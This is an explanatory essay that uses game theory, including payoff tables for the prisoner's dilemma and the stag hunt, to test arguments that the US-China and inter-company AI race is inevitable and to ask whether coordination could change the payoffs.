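# Game-theoretic arguments that AI development is inevitable, and whether coordination can change the payoffs

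## Games, payoffs and what it means to change them

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many people describe their competition as a race. Some conclude that the race cannot stop. They argue that someone will build ever more powerful AI whatever any one company or government decides, because each would lose too much by holding back while a rival continued. Others reply that the companies or their governments could change the gains and losses behind this reasoning. In September 2026 the heads of rival AI companies called for restraint, although Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), thought that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Two months later *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, by Craig Martin and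 Michael Kelly (2026), argued that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries.

Both sides use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Readers need a few of its terms to follow the dispute.

### The parts of a game

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and payoffs. A player here might be a company or a government. A strategy is a plan of action, which in the simplest games is a single choice. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. Often the numbers only rank the outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that scoring three outcomes 2, 1 and 0 gives the same ranking as scoring them 100, 99 and 1, and that comparing these scores between players is meaningless. Payoffs can also include concern for others, so if the head of a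 company cares about public safety, that concern is already part of the number.

Two AI developers, A and B, can each race or hold back. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and spending less on safety. Holding back might mean pausing (stopping the development of more capable AI for a time) or pacing (continuing, but no faster than safety work can keep up with), but the difference does not matter for now. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

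| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A chooses a row but not a column, so A only partly controls the outcome. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* treats this partial control as the mark of strategic interaction. A can still work out a best response, the choice with the highest payoff given what B does. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is A's best response whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy for A, and the same is true for B.

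So both race, and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Both players would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 3, but that cell is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 4 by switching to racing while the other does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard names for the four payoffs. T, the temptation, is the payoff for racing while the other player holds back (4 in the table). R, the reward, is what each gets if both hold back (3). P, the punishment, is what each gets if both race (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets for holding back while the other races (0).

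### Four games from four numbers

Which game A and B are playing depends on the order of these payoffs, which three comparisons mostly determine. Two of them appear in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026), a study of how cooperation spreads among neighbours on a grid. T minus R measures the temptation to defect when the other player cooperates, and S minus P measures the risk of cooperating when the other does not. The third comparison, between R and P, shows whether the players would rather both hold back or both race.

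The table above is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs ranked T, R, P, S from best to worst. The name comes from a story about two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Because racing is dominant, A can choose it by looking only at its own payoffs, without suspecting B of anything or knowing what B wants.

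A bare promise therefore achieves nothing in this game. If A and B agree to hold back, each still gets 3 for keeping its word and 4 for breaking it, assuming the other keeps its own. Letting one of them go first does not help. In an example from David Hume, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens second does not help with the first harvest, because the other would have no reason to return the help the next day, and both lose their crops. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement, either by an authority that punishes cheating or by the players themselves, if they will deal with each other for long enough to punish it.

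If only T changes, from 4 to 2, the payoff order becomes R, T, P, S, and the game is a stag hunt.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, but can each catch a hare alone. If B holds back, A's best response is to hold back too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If B races, A's best response is to race, for 1 rather than 0. Neither player has a dominant strategy, and the game has two equilibria, in which both hold back or both race. Both players prefer the first, but they can still end up in the second because holding back alone brings the worst payoff.

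A's choice therefore depends on what A expects B to do. Let q be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 3q to A on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is better when q is above one half. This threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not only their order. If T were 2.5, the game would still be a stag hunt, but A would have to be more than two-thirds sure that B would hold back.

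An agreement in a stag hunt needs assurance. A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that once each side of a treaty is sure the other will comply, strictly speaking no enforcement is needed, and the hard part is verification. Talking beforehand may help, but only so much, because in the table above a player who secretly plans to race still gains if the other holds back (2 instead of 1), and so has reason to give the same assurances as an honest player. Observation is more reliable. If A holds back first and B can see it, B's best response is to hold back too, and A, knowing this, can safely go first. This solution, which was not available to Hume's farmers, depends on A being unable to start racing again in secret.

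Deadlock has the order T, P, R, S. The players prefer racing together to holding back together.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two developers might both prefer a race to mutual restraint if they think the danger is slight and every month of delay is expensive. Racing is then dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but neither developer regrets the result. Oye (1985) gives a Cold War example in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on why states sometimes cooperate without a world government. If the Soviet Union and the United States both preferred an arms race to arms control, they had nothing to negotiate about. The same holds if only one of the two has this preference. An inspection regime doesn't help in such a deadlock, because the players have no common interest for it to protect. At least one player would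 have to come to value the outcomes differently before an agreement was possible.

In harmony, finally, holding back is the best choice whatever the other player does.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A developer in this position would stop without any agreement, even if it were certain that its rival would continue, perhaps because a second racer would make a bad situation worse for everyone, including the developer. Oye compares it to a convinced free trader, who wants open borders at home regardless of the tariffs abroad.

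In the remaining combination, T is above R and S is above P. This is the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and each wants to keep going only if the other swerves.

### Changing a choice, an equilibrium or a payoff

The claim that the AI race could go differently can mean several things, some harder to bring about than others.

A player can change its choice without changing the game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both players are racing and A alone decides to stop. A's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and B's rises from 1 to 4. The table of payoffs is still the same, and B has no reason to stop too. A company leader who objects that stopping alone would only give a competitor the lead is describing this situation, and is right if the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

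The players can also move together from one equilibrium to another. In a stag hunt, both could go from racing (1 each) to holding back (3 each). The payoffs again stay the same, but each player's expectation of the other changes. The difficulty is timing and trust, because a player who holds back alone gets 0. A prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the players can't make this move.

Somebody can also change a quantity that sets the payoffs, such as the size of the prize for winning or the harm a disaster would do. The players remain as free and self-interested as before, but their choices now lead to different payoffs. Bruns (2018) maps these transformations in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, a paper on how people manage shared resources. For example, a prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt if rules with enforceable sanctions make defection less attractive, so that each player's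 best and second-best outcomes change places.

For example, fining a developer that races while the other holds back would lower T in the first table and leave R, P and S at 3, 1 and 0.

| Fine | T | Game | How sure A must be of B before holding back pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Holding back never pays |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Holding back never pays |
| 1 | 3 | Borderline | Even certainty only makes the choices equal |
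| 1.5 | 2.5 | Stag hunt | More than 67% |
| 2 | 2 | Stag hunt | More than 50% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | Stag hunt | More than 40% |

If the players meet only once, a fine changes what they do only if it exceeds the gap between T and R, which is 1. A fine of 0.5 would leave their choices unchanged. Above 1, every increase in the fine helps, because A can hold back on weaker evidence that B will do the same.

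But even a very large fine of this kind does not remove the bad equilibrium, in which both developers race. Each still gets 1 by racing on and 0 by stopping alone, whatever the value of T. The fine makes mutual restraint stable, but the players would still have to make the joint move just described to reach it. Removing the racing equilibrium requires S to exceed P. Bruns describes this change as swapping the two lowest payoffs, which turns the stag hunt into harmony. Guaranteeing a share of the benefits to a developer that holds back would help by raising S. A fine on all racing, whether or not the rival also races, would help by lowering P as well as T. If that fine were 2 points, T would fall to 2 and P to −1, making holding back the dominant strategy.

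Payoffs do change in practice, sometimes because the players change them. Oye wrote, "Governments need not necessarily accept circumstances as given." A state that buys defensive rather than offensive weapons has less to gain from a surprise attack, which reduces its rival's fear of one. Publicising an agreement makes breaking it more damaging to whoever breaks it. Some of these steps are risky, since a state that gives up its chance to exploit others may become easier to exploit. Persuasion can also change how a state understands its interests, without any change in weapons. In the first round of strategic arms talks, American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side can attack and survive.

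### What a payoff table can prove

Given the payoffs in the first table, racing is necessarily the dominant strategy for a player who wants the highest payoff. When a game has two equilibria, the mathematics alone does not determine which one the players will reach. In either case, it cannot show that the payoffs describe the world. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model of the AI race that is a prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values and a stag hunt for others, so even people who agree on the model can disagree about which game is being played. The model also assumes two countries with identical payoffs, the same information and a single moment of choice, and the paper lists each of these assumptions as something that could change the result.

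Both developers racing is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock, so observing a race doesn't show which of the three games they are playing. Political scientists faced the same problem before it arose for AI. Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international conflicts to which scholars had applied them. Following Wagner, Oye advised considering deadlock first, by checking that two rivals had a common interest before asking why they failed to realise it.

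Statements by the people involved can help narrow down which game is being played, if they are sincere. A developer who says "we would stop if everyone else did" may mean only that R is above P, which rules out deadlock but fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Which of the two applies depends on what the developer would do if it knew for certain that every rival had already stopped. If it would carry on and take the lead, T is above R and a promise to stop will not hold without enforcement. If it would stop too, it needs a way to find out what its rivals are doing.

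## Stating the argument in full, as technology leaders make it

People who say that nobody can stop the AI race seldom set out their reasoning step by step. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came close in January 2026. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

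1. People can build AI that outperforms the best human experts in most fields.
2. Several companies, in more than one country, are able to build it.
3. Being second would be very bad.
4. If one developer holds back, the rest will carry on.
5. Nobody could check or enforce an agreement under which they all held back.
6. So the only reasonable course for each developer is to race.

Amodei supplied all five premises. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company does not build it, he argued, others will do so "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going and might subjugate the rest. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology is so valuable and there is no means of enforcement.

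He did not quite reach that conclusion, though, and the premises don't establish it. They give a developer a reason not to fall behind, but a developer with a year's lead can spend part of it on safety and still be first, so it need not race. In January Amodei thought that democracies had room for a "slight moderation" if they denied China advanced chips and used the extra lead to build more carefully. By September he wanted companies to slow down, but again only as far as their lead allowed. He warned that unrestrained Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than that (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Not everyone accepts that this differs from racing. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to the January essay, took it as a commitment to racing, on the ground that others will go ahead regardless.

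### Three arguments that people run together

"If we don't, someone else will" is the replacement argument. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), written by three people at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, is a pure example. It argues that AI agents able to replace human workers are bound to come, so the only real choice is to hasten them or wait for others to build them. The argument doesn't depend on it being bad to come second, but it does assume that the others would finish at about the same time and with about the same result. If it works, it only removes an objection to taking part, because a company that makes no difference by staying out still has no duty to join in.

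The dominance argument holds that racing is best for a developer whatever the others do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to making it in 2024, in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He thought a country a few months behind might never catch up, so each side would be too tempted to break any treaty. The same essay quotes Hunter Ash, who contrasted AI with nuclear weapons in 2026. A country can deter an attack by owning nuclear weapons without firing them. To those who fear superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), building it is the same as firing it, and a country that has kept its promise not to build it has nothing to retaliate with.

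American politicians usually offer a shorter version, in which China takes the place of all the other developers. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). That month President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects earlier examples from both parties. Vice President Vance feared that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China by innovating faster, not by regulating, and Senator Chuck Schumer warned that a country behind in AI would be behind in everything. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth judged moving too slowly to be a greater danger than imperfect alignment,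 meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users.

Bessent's sentence covers only the case in which China races. For racing to be dominant, the United States would also have to do better by racing if China had really stopped. Bessent did not say this, and someone who accepts all five premises can still deny it. The premises support only the claims that you should race if you expect the others to race, and that you have reason to expect it because nobody could check a promise to stop.

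The lesser-evil argument is that somebody will build advanced AI first, so it had better be a careful developer or a democratic country. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance, and that the West should therefore develop and adopt AI as fast as it could. Anthropic argues in a paper on the United States and China in 2028 that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that declining to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

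This argument depends on a comparison between the possible winners, which critics have attacked. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that authoritarian rule describes how a country treats its own people and does not by itself make that country a threat to others. Amodei concedes that Chinese citizens are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. To justify a race, he also needs to show that a Chinese lead would endanger people elsewhere. That may well be true, but showing it takes evidence about foreign policy and military power, not just a description of China's government.

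| Premise | Replacement | Dominance | Lesser evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build it | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 2. Several developers can | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 3. Being second is very bad | Not needed | Needed | Needed only if the wrong developer comes first |
| 4. The rest carry on | Needed, and at nearly the same speed | Needed only in the sense that one's restraint would not prompt the others' | Needed |
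| 5. No enforceable agreement | Not needed for one developer's choice | Needed | Needed |
| Unstated addition | The result is much the same whoever builds it | Racing also pays if the others hold back | The favoured developer is safer, and stays so while racing |

The bottom row shows why a speaker can't freely combine the replacement and lesser-evil arguments. If the result is much the same whoever builds the technology, it hardly matters that a careful company builds it first. But if it matters a great deal, that company's decision to take part changes the outcome, so the company can't excuse itself by saying the same thing would have happened anyway.

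### Who would stop if the others did

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given the clearest conditional promise to support a pause. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied, "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. A year earlier, he told Axios (2025) that without international rules nations would end up competing. The journalist Robert Wright, whose newsletter New Savanna excerpts, thought this promise was easy to make because nobody expected the other companies to agree.

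Amodei, also at Davos, expected AI to match people at nearly everything within a year or two, and said he wished he had the five to ten years Hassabis predicted. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, the moderator said, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei replied that adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to get. But if the United States stopped selling China chips, he said, the question would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident they could work it out. So Amodei accepts premise 5 for the United States and China but not for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is why company leaders who say agreement is impossible should specify which agreement they mean.

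The most public statements came on 12 September 2026, after Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns an AI developer, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct. Altman had already told Axios (2026) that progress on safety would probably set his company's speed from then on. None of the three promised in these remarks to stop if others stopped. Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to show they agreed on what "slow" means. David Sacks, a former Trump official who thinks slowing down helps adversaries catch up, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

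In November, Amodei (2026) described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. Only the first concerns a race. The other two would still apply if every rival had stopped, which suggests that Amodei would not want a full halt even with a perfect treaty. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, a commitment that does not depend on what rivals do. If he means it, he opposes stopping in present circumstances but does not think that racing is always best.

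### What "inevitable" can mean

Amodei opened his January essay by calling the arrival of powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", and later suggested that the outcome was probably settled when people invented the transistor, or even when they learned to control fire. Taken literally, this claim is compatible with powerful AI arriving at almost any date, since the transistor is nearly eighty years old and the control of fire is older than our species.

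In *On Inevitability* (2026), the software engineer Fernando Borretti objected that "inevitable" covers the whole future, and over a long enough future nearly anything will happen. Everyone dies eventually, but nobody takes that as a reason to die today. He proposed calling a technology "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so that the claim is definite enough to be wrong. "Someone will build superintelligence eventually" might be true while "someone will build it within ten years, whatever governments do" is false. Even if the second statement were true, it would not show that a particular company has to build superintelligence, or how fast.

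Altman makes only the weakest of these claims in his best-known remark on the subject. In a February 2023 post, quoted in Toppagent's *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Vision for 2026 and Beyond*, he wrote that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop the development of human-level AI "forever", a view compatible with wanting a five-year pause.

Stronger claims rest on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path, which inventors and governments can hardly alter. Its best evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same way to smelt aluminium, an example Barnett and his co-authors use. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, found such coincidences in every field of technology and reasoned that if history ran again, similar inventions would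 appear in a similar order. Connor Martin sees a related "collective fatalism" among AI developers, the belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it.

Double discoveries do show that some inventors were dispensable. If Hall had taken up another trade, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. But Hall and Héroult were young men with modest equipment. Borretti counts two companies at the frontier of AI, both in one city, each spending hundreds of billions of dollars and hiring from the same small group of researchers. He asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" His count is too low, since Google and several Chinese developers are close behind, but even a dozen companies are few enough for governments to regulate.

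Other critics point to technologies that people gave up or held back. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) cites smartphones, which seemed a fact of life until American schools began to ban them, though the bans only limit how people use an existing invention. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) offers closer comparisons, including biological weapons, nuclear testing and human cloning. These cases show that states can restrain a technology that some of them want, although Sharpe grants that the comparison is imperfect, and he did not think a pause on all frontier AI was feasible when he wrote. Luke Drago, who runs an AI start-up, argues more modestly in *Technocalvinism* that people can influence which technologies come first, even if they cannot prevent any of them for good.

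Determinists have a good reply, which is that costs fall. If a training run (the computation that produces a model) costs $1 billion, only a few companies can pay for it. In a discussion of *The Adolescence of Technology* on the forum LessWrong, one reader cited an estimate that better algorithms triple what developers get from the same computing power each year. At that rate, the run would cost about $4 million after five years, and far more organisations could afford it. Any restraint that relies on having few developers would become harder to maintain every year.

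The same reader also estimated how long restraint could delay a dangerous system. Developers were increasing the computing power of their largest runs four- or fivefold a year. If governments stopped that growth and only the algorithms improved, a dangerous system that was otherwise five years away would take about twelve. These rates predate the much faster progress that Amodei reported in September 2026, so the delay would now probably be shorter. Falling costs are a reason to think that restraint will not last forever, but not that a delay of seven years, or even two, would be worthless.

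### What one developer's withdrawal would change

The weak point of the replacement argument is the phrase "nearly as fast," because even a small delay may matter. Amodei himself believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety.

Suppose company A will finish a decisive AI system in month 24, company B in month 27, and company C, in a rival country, in month 33. If A finishes in month 24, the chance of losing control of the system is 10%. B is less careful, so its chance would be 15% if it finished in the same month. Each month of delay gives safety researchers time to lower the risk by one percentage point. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to compare what might happen if A withdrew.

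| | Who is first, and when | Delay | Chance of losing control | Lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A continues | A, month 24 | None | 10% | 9 months |
| A withdraws, B carries on as before | B, month 27 | 3 months | 12% | 6 months |
| A withdraws, B hires A's researchers | B, month 25 | 1 month | 14% | 8 months |
| A withdraws, B has no leader to copy | B, month 31 | 7 months | 8% | 2 months |

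B's carelessness adds five points of risk and each month of delay removes one, so A's withdrawal makes the world safer only if it delays the result by more than five months. Replacement fails in every row, because A's choice always changes the date, the winner and the risk. But this doesn't mean A should withdraw, because in two of the three cases withdrawing makes things worse, as expected under the lesser-evil argument.

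Which row is realistic depends largely on how much followers learn from the leader. Arbel and Tokson give reasons to think followers learn a lot. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own on the answers. The short gap between o1 and DeepSeek's model looks like evidence that the leader is easy to replace, but if DeepSeek moved so fast because OpenAI had gone first, it is also evidence that OpenAI's restraint would have slowed DeepSeek down.

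Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that this helps much when a whole country holds back. Commenting on Sharpe, he argued that an American slowdown without a lasting agreement would narrow the gap with China and leave less room for safety work when it mattered most. Another commenter, Larks, listed three reasons a slowdown might not have this effect. China might gain a lead so large that it had room to be careful, it might feel less pressure and pause as well, or it might slow down because it had been copying American models. Shulman thought the first two unlikely. He thought the third was partly right, but expected the gap to close anyway and most of the slowing to come early, when it matters less.

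The last row of the table shows Shulman's worry. The chance of losing control is lowest there, but B is only two months ahead of C. If C was also copying A and is delayed by the same four months as B, B's lead is six months. Somebody who fears C more than a loss of control could reasonably prefer any other row.

Anthropic's strategy is hard to reconcile with the replacement argument. Amodei wrote in November that he founded the company believing it could make AI less risky than it would otherwise have been, by developing safety methods that others adopt and by showing that careful practices can succeed commercially. In the same passage he acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Both statements imply that Anthropic's presence makes a difference, possibly for the worse in the case of acceleration. If the company claims credit for reducing risk, it also has to count the effect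 of speeding up the field.

Even a developer that would never have come first can change the result by withdrawing. In the example, B is three months behind A, and C is nine months behind. If B withdraws, A could take six months longer and still keep a three-month lead. If A spent that time on safety, the chance of losing control would fall from 10% to 4%.

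## Filling in the payoffs to find out which game is being played

The payoffs in the earlier tables were bare numbers, and anyone could replace them with others. Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, build theirs from four quantities that people can dispute one at a time. In their model two countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of AI development and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The baseline is close to pacing, and the faster option is racing. Exactly one of the countries will then develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The four quantities are:

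- A, the gain to the country that develops AGI first.
- B, the gain to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- x, the chance that the slower country comes first anyway when only one of them races. It lies between zero and one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c, the cost to each country of the extra danger if either of them races. We can read it as an average, so that a 10% chance of a disaster costing 20 counts as 2.

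The table gives the resulting payoffs, with an example in which A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3.

| Payoff | What the country does | Formula | If c = 1 | If c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| R | Paces, as does its rival | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| P | Races, as does its rival | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 4 |
| S | Paces alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 2.4 |

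Suppose the rival is pacing. A country that races raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. Its gain is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), but racing also subtracts c from its payoff. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds the gain, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In the example, the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, so racing against a pacing rival is worthwhile if c is 1 but not if c is 2.

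Both countries racing is an equilibrium in either case. Once the rival races, a country bears the cost c whatever it does, so slowing down only cuts its chance of coming first from 50% to 30%. This lowers its payoff by 1.6, whatever the value of c. A greater danger therefore makes mutual restraint stable too, but both countries racing remains an equilibrium.

A greater danger does reduce how much a country must trust its rival to choose restraint. Compared with racing, pacing leaves a country better off by c − 1.6 if its rival also paces and worse off by 1.6 if its rival races. Pacing is therefore the better bet when the chance that the rival will pace is above 1.6/c, which is 80% when c is 2, 40% when c is 4 and 10% when c is 16.

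All this assumes that one racer creates the whole danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two might create more. Suppose one racer lowers each country's payoff by 2, and two racers lower it by 4. Then P falls to 2, below the 2.4 a country gets by pacing alone, and pacing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. A leader who says "they are racing, so the danger exists anyway" is assuming that a second racer adds little to it, which in this example means lowering each country's payoff by less than a further 1.6.

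### How likely a disaster has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the August 2026 essay, addresses the same question using the probability of disaster. Holding back here means pausing, so if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes. If one side builds it first and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses L. With probability p, the builder loses control and each side loses D. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

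| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player pauses | 0 | −(1 − p)L − pD |
| Player builds | (1 − p)W − pD | (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD |

If the rival pauses, building is worse than pausing when pD is greater than (1 − p)W. Rearranged, this means that p is greater than W/(W + D). Below that crossover the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. (The essay sets L equal to W, so that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses.)

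| Chance of losing control | Stag hunt if losing control is worse than winning is good by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

Hunter Ash argued that mutual restraint fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The last row shows that this is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good. The essay describes a ninefold weight on doom as conservative, since losing control would probably mean extinction.

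Company leaders' estimates of the risk are high enough for the test to matter. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more. Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The essay concludes from the leaders' own estimates that game theory should not rule out an agreement with China.

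This is plausible for Amodei and Musk, though at exactly 10% it holds only if they think losing control is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. We can't tell for Altman and Hassabis, because "not zero" could mean 1% or 40%. Governments are also players in this game, and their estimates are harder to find. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but the essay leaves open how to interpret the remark.

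These figures may also be too high for this purpose, because the leaders were presumably estimating the risk while several developers are competing. The crossover depends on the risk to a developer whose rivals have stopped, who could work more slowly and carefully. If the risk is 10% in a race but 3% for a lone builder, the temptation to build alone disappears only if losing control is more than 32 times as bad as winning is good. The essay uses the same p in both situations, which makes restraint look easier to sustain than it may be.

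### Why the cost of losing drops out

The crossover W/(W + D) does not depend on L, the harm from losing the race. This is surprising, because most people give fear of losing as their reason for racing. But the crossover comes from the left-hand column of the table, where the rival has paused and cannot win, and L appears only in the right-hand column, where the rival builds. A larger L therefore can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

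The fear of losing still matters, because the stronger it is, the more trust a pause requires. If W is 10, D is 90 and p is 15%, building alone is worth −5, so the game is a stag hunt. When L is 10, pausing is the better bet only if a player is at least 63% sure that its rival will pause too. When L is 50, the player must be at least 84% sure.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival, which it compares with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". On these numbers, such officials could be rational if they seriously doubt that the rival will stop.

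The result also depends on what the two sides have agreed to do. In the RAND model, one country comes second even when both pace, so the payoff for coming second still affects the choice between pacing and racing. If coming second were a disaster, with B at −6 instead of 2, the gain from racing alone would double to 3.2. With c at 2, that would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to pause removes the fear of losing for as long as it lasts, but an agreement to pace, which the company heads called for in September 2026, does not.

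A pause might also end, so a leader may want to win now to avoid the risk of losing later. Such a leader in effect adds some of L to W.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite result from the essay. Tan assumes that one of two developers will deploy AGI, and compares the one that deploys first with the one that follows. If the AGI escapes control, both suffer equally, so this harm cancels out of the comparison.

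Suppose deployment costs 1, the winner takes everything, and the chance of keeping control is 80%. Deploying first is better than following if the prize is worth more than 1.25, however bad a disaster would be. But if a disaster causes a loss of 40, deploying has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 11.25. Between those two values, a developer deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if its rival goes first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster doubles to 80, the top of the range rises to 21.25 and the bottom stays at 1.25.

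Tan's result and the essay's are compatible. When choosing whether to build, a developer can ignore the shared disaster if its rival is certain to build, and the harm from losing if its rival is certain to pause. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. But two developers already racing might still stop together, and Tan's comparison omits that outcome.

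Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They think no such rival exists, because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

### The case for a trust dilemma

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, had questioned the comparison with an arms race before either of these models appeared. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, pointed out that the winner of this one might be the AI itself. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replied to people who think the race is obvious because everyone is hurrying. Chess champions could be playing fiercely in a place where all the prizes are for checkers, and playing chess would still be a bad strategy. Similarly, cities could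 really be competing to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses held treasure or soldiers, and winning might not be in anyone's interest.

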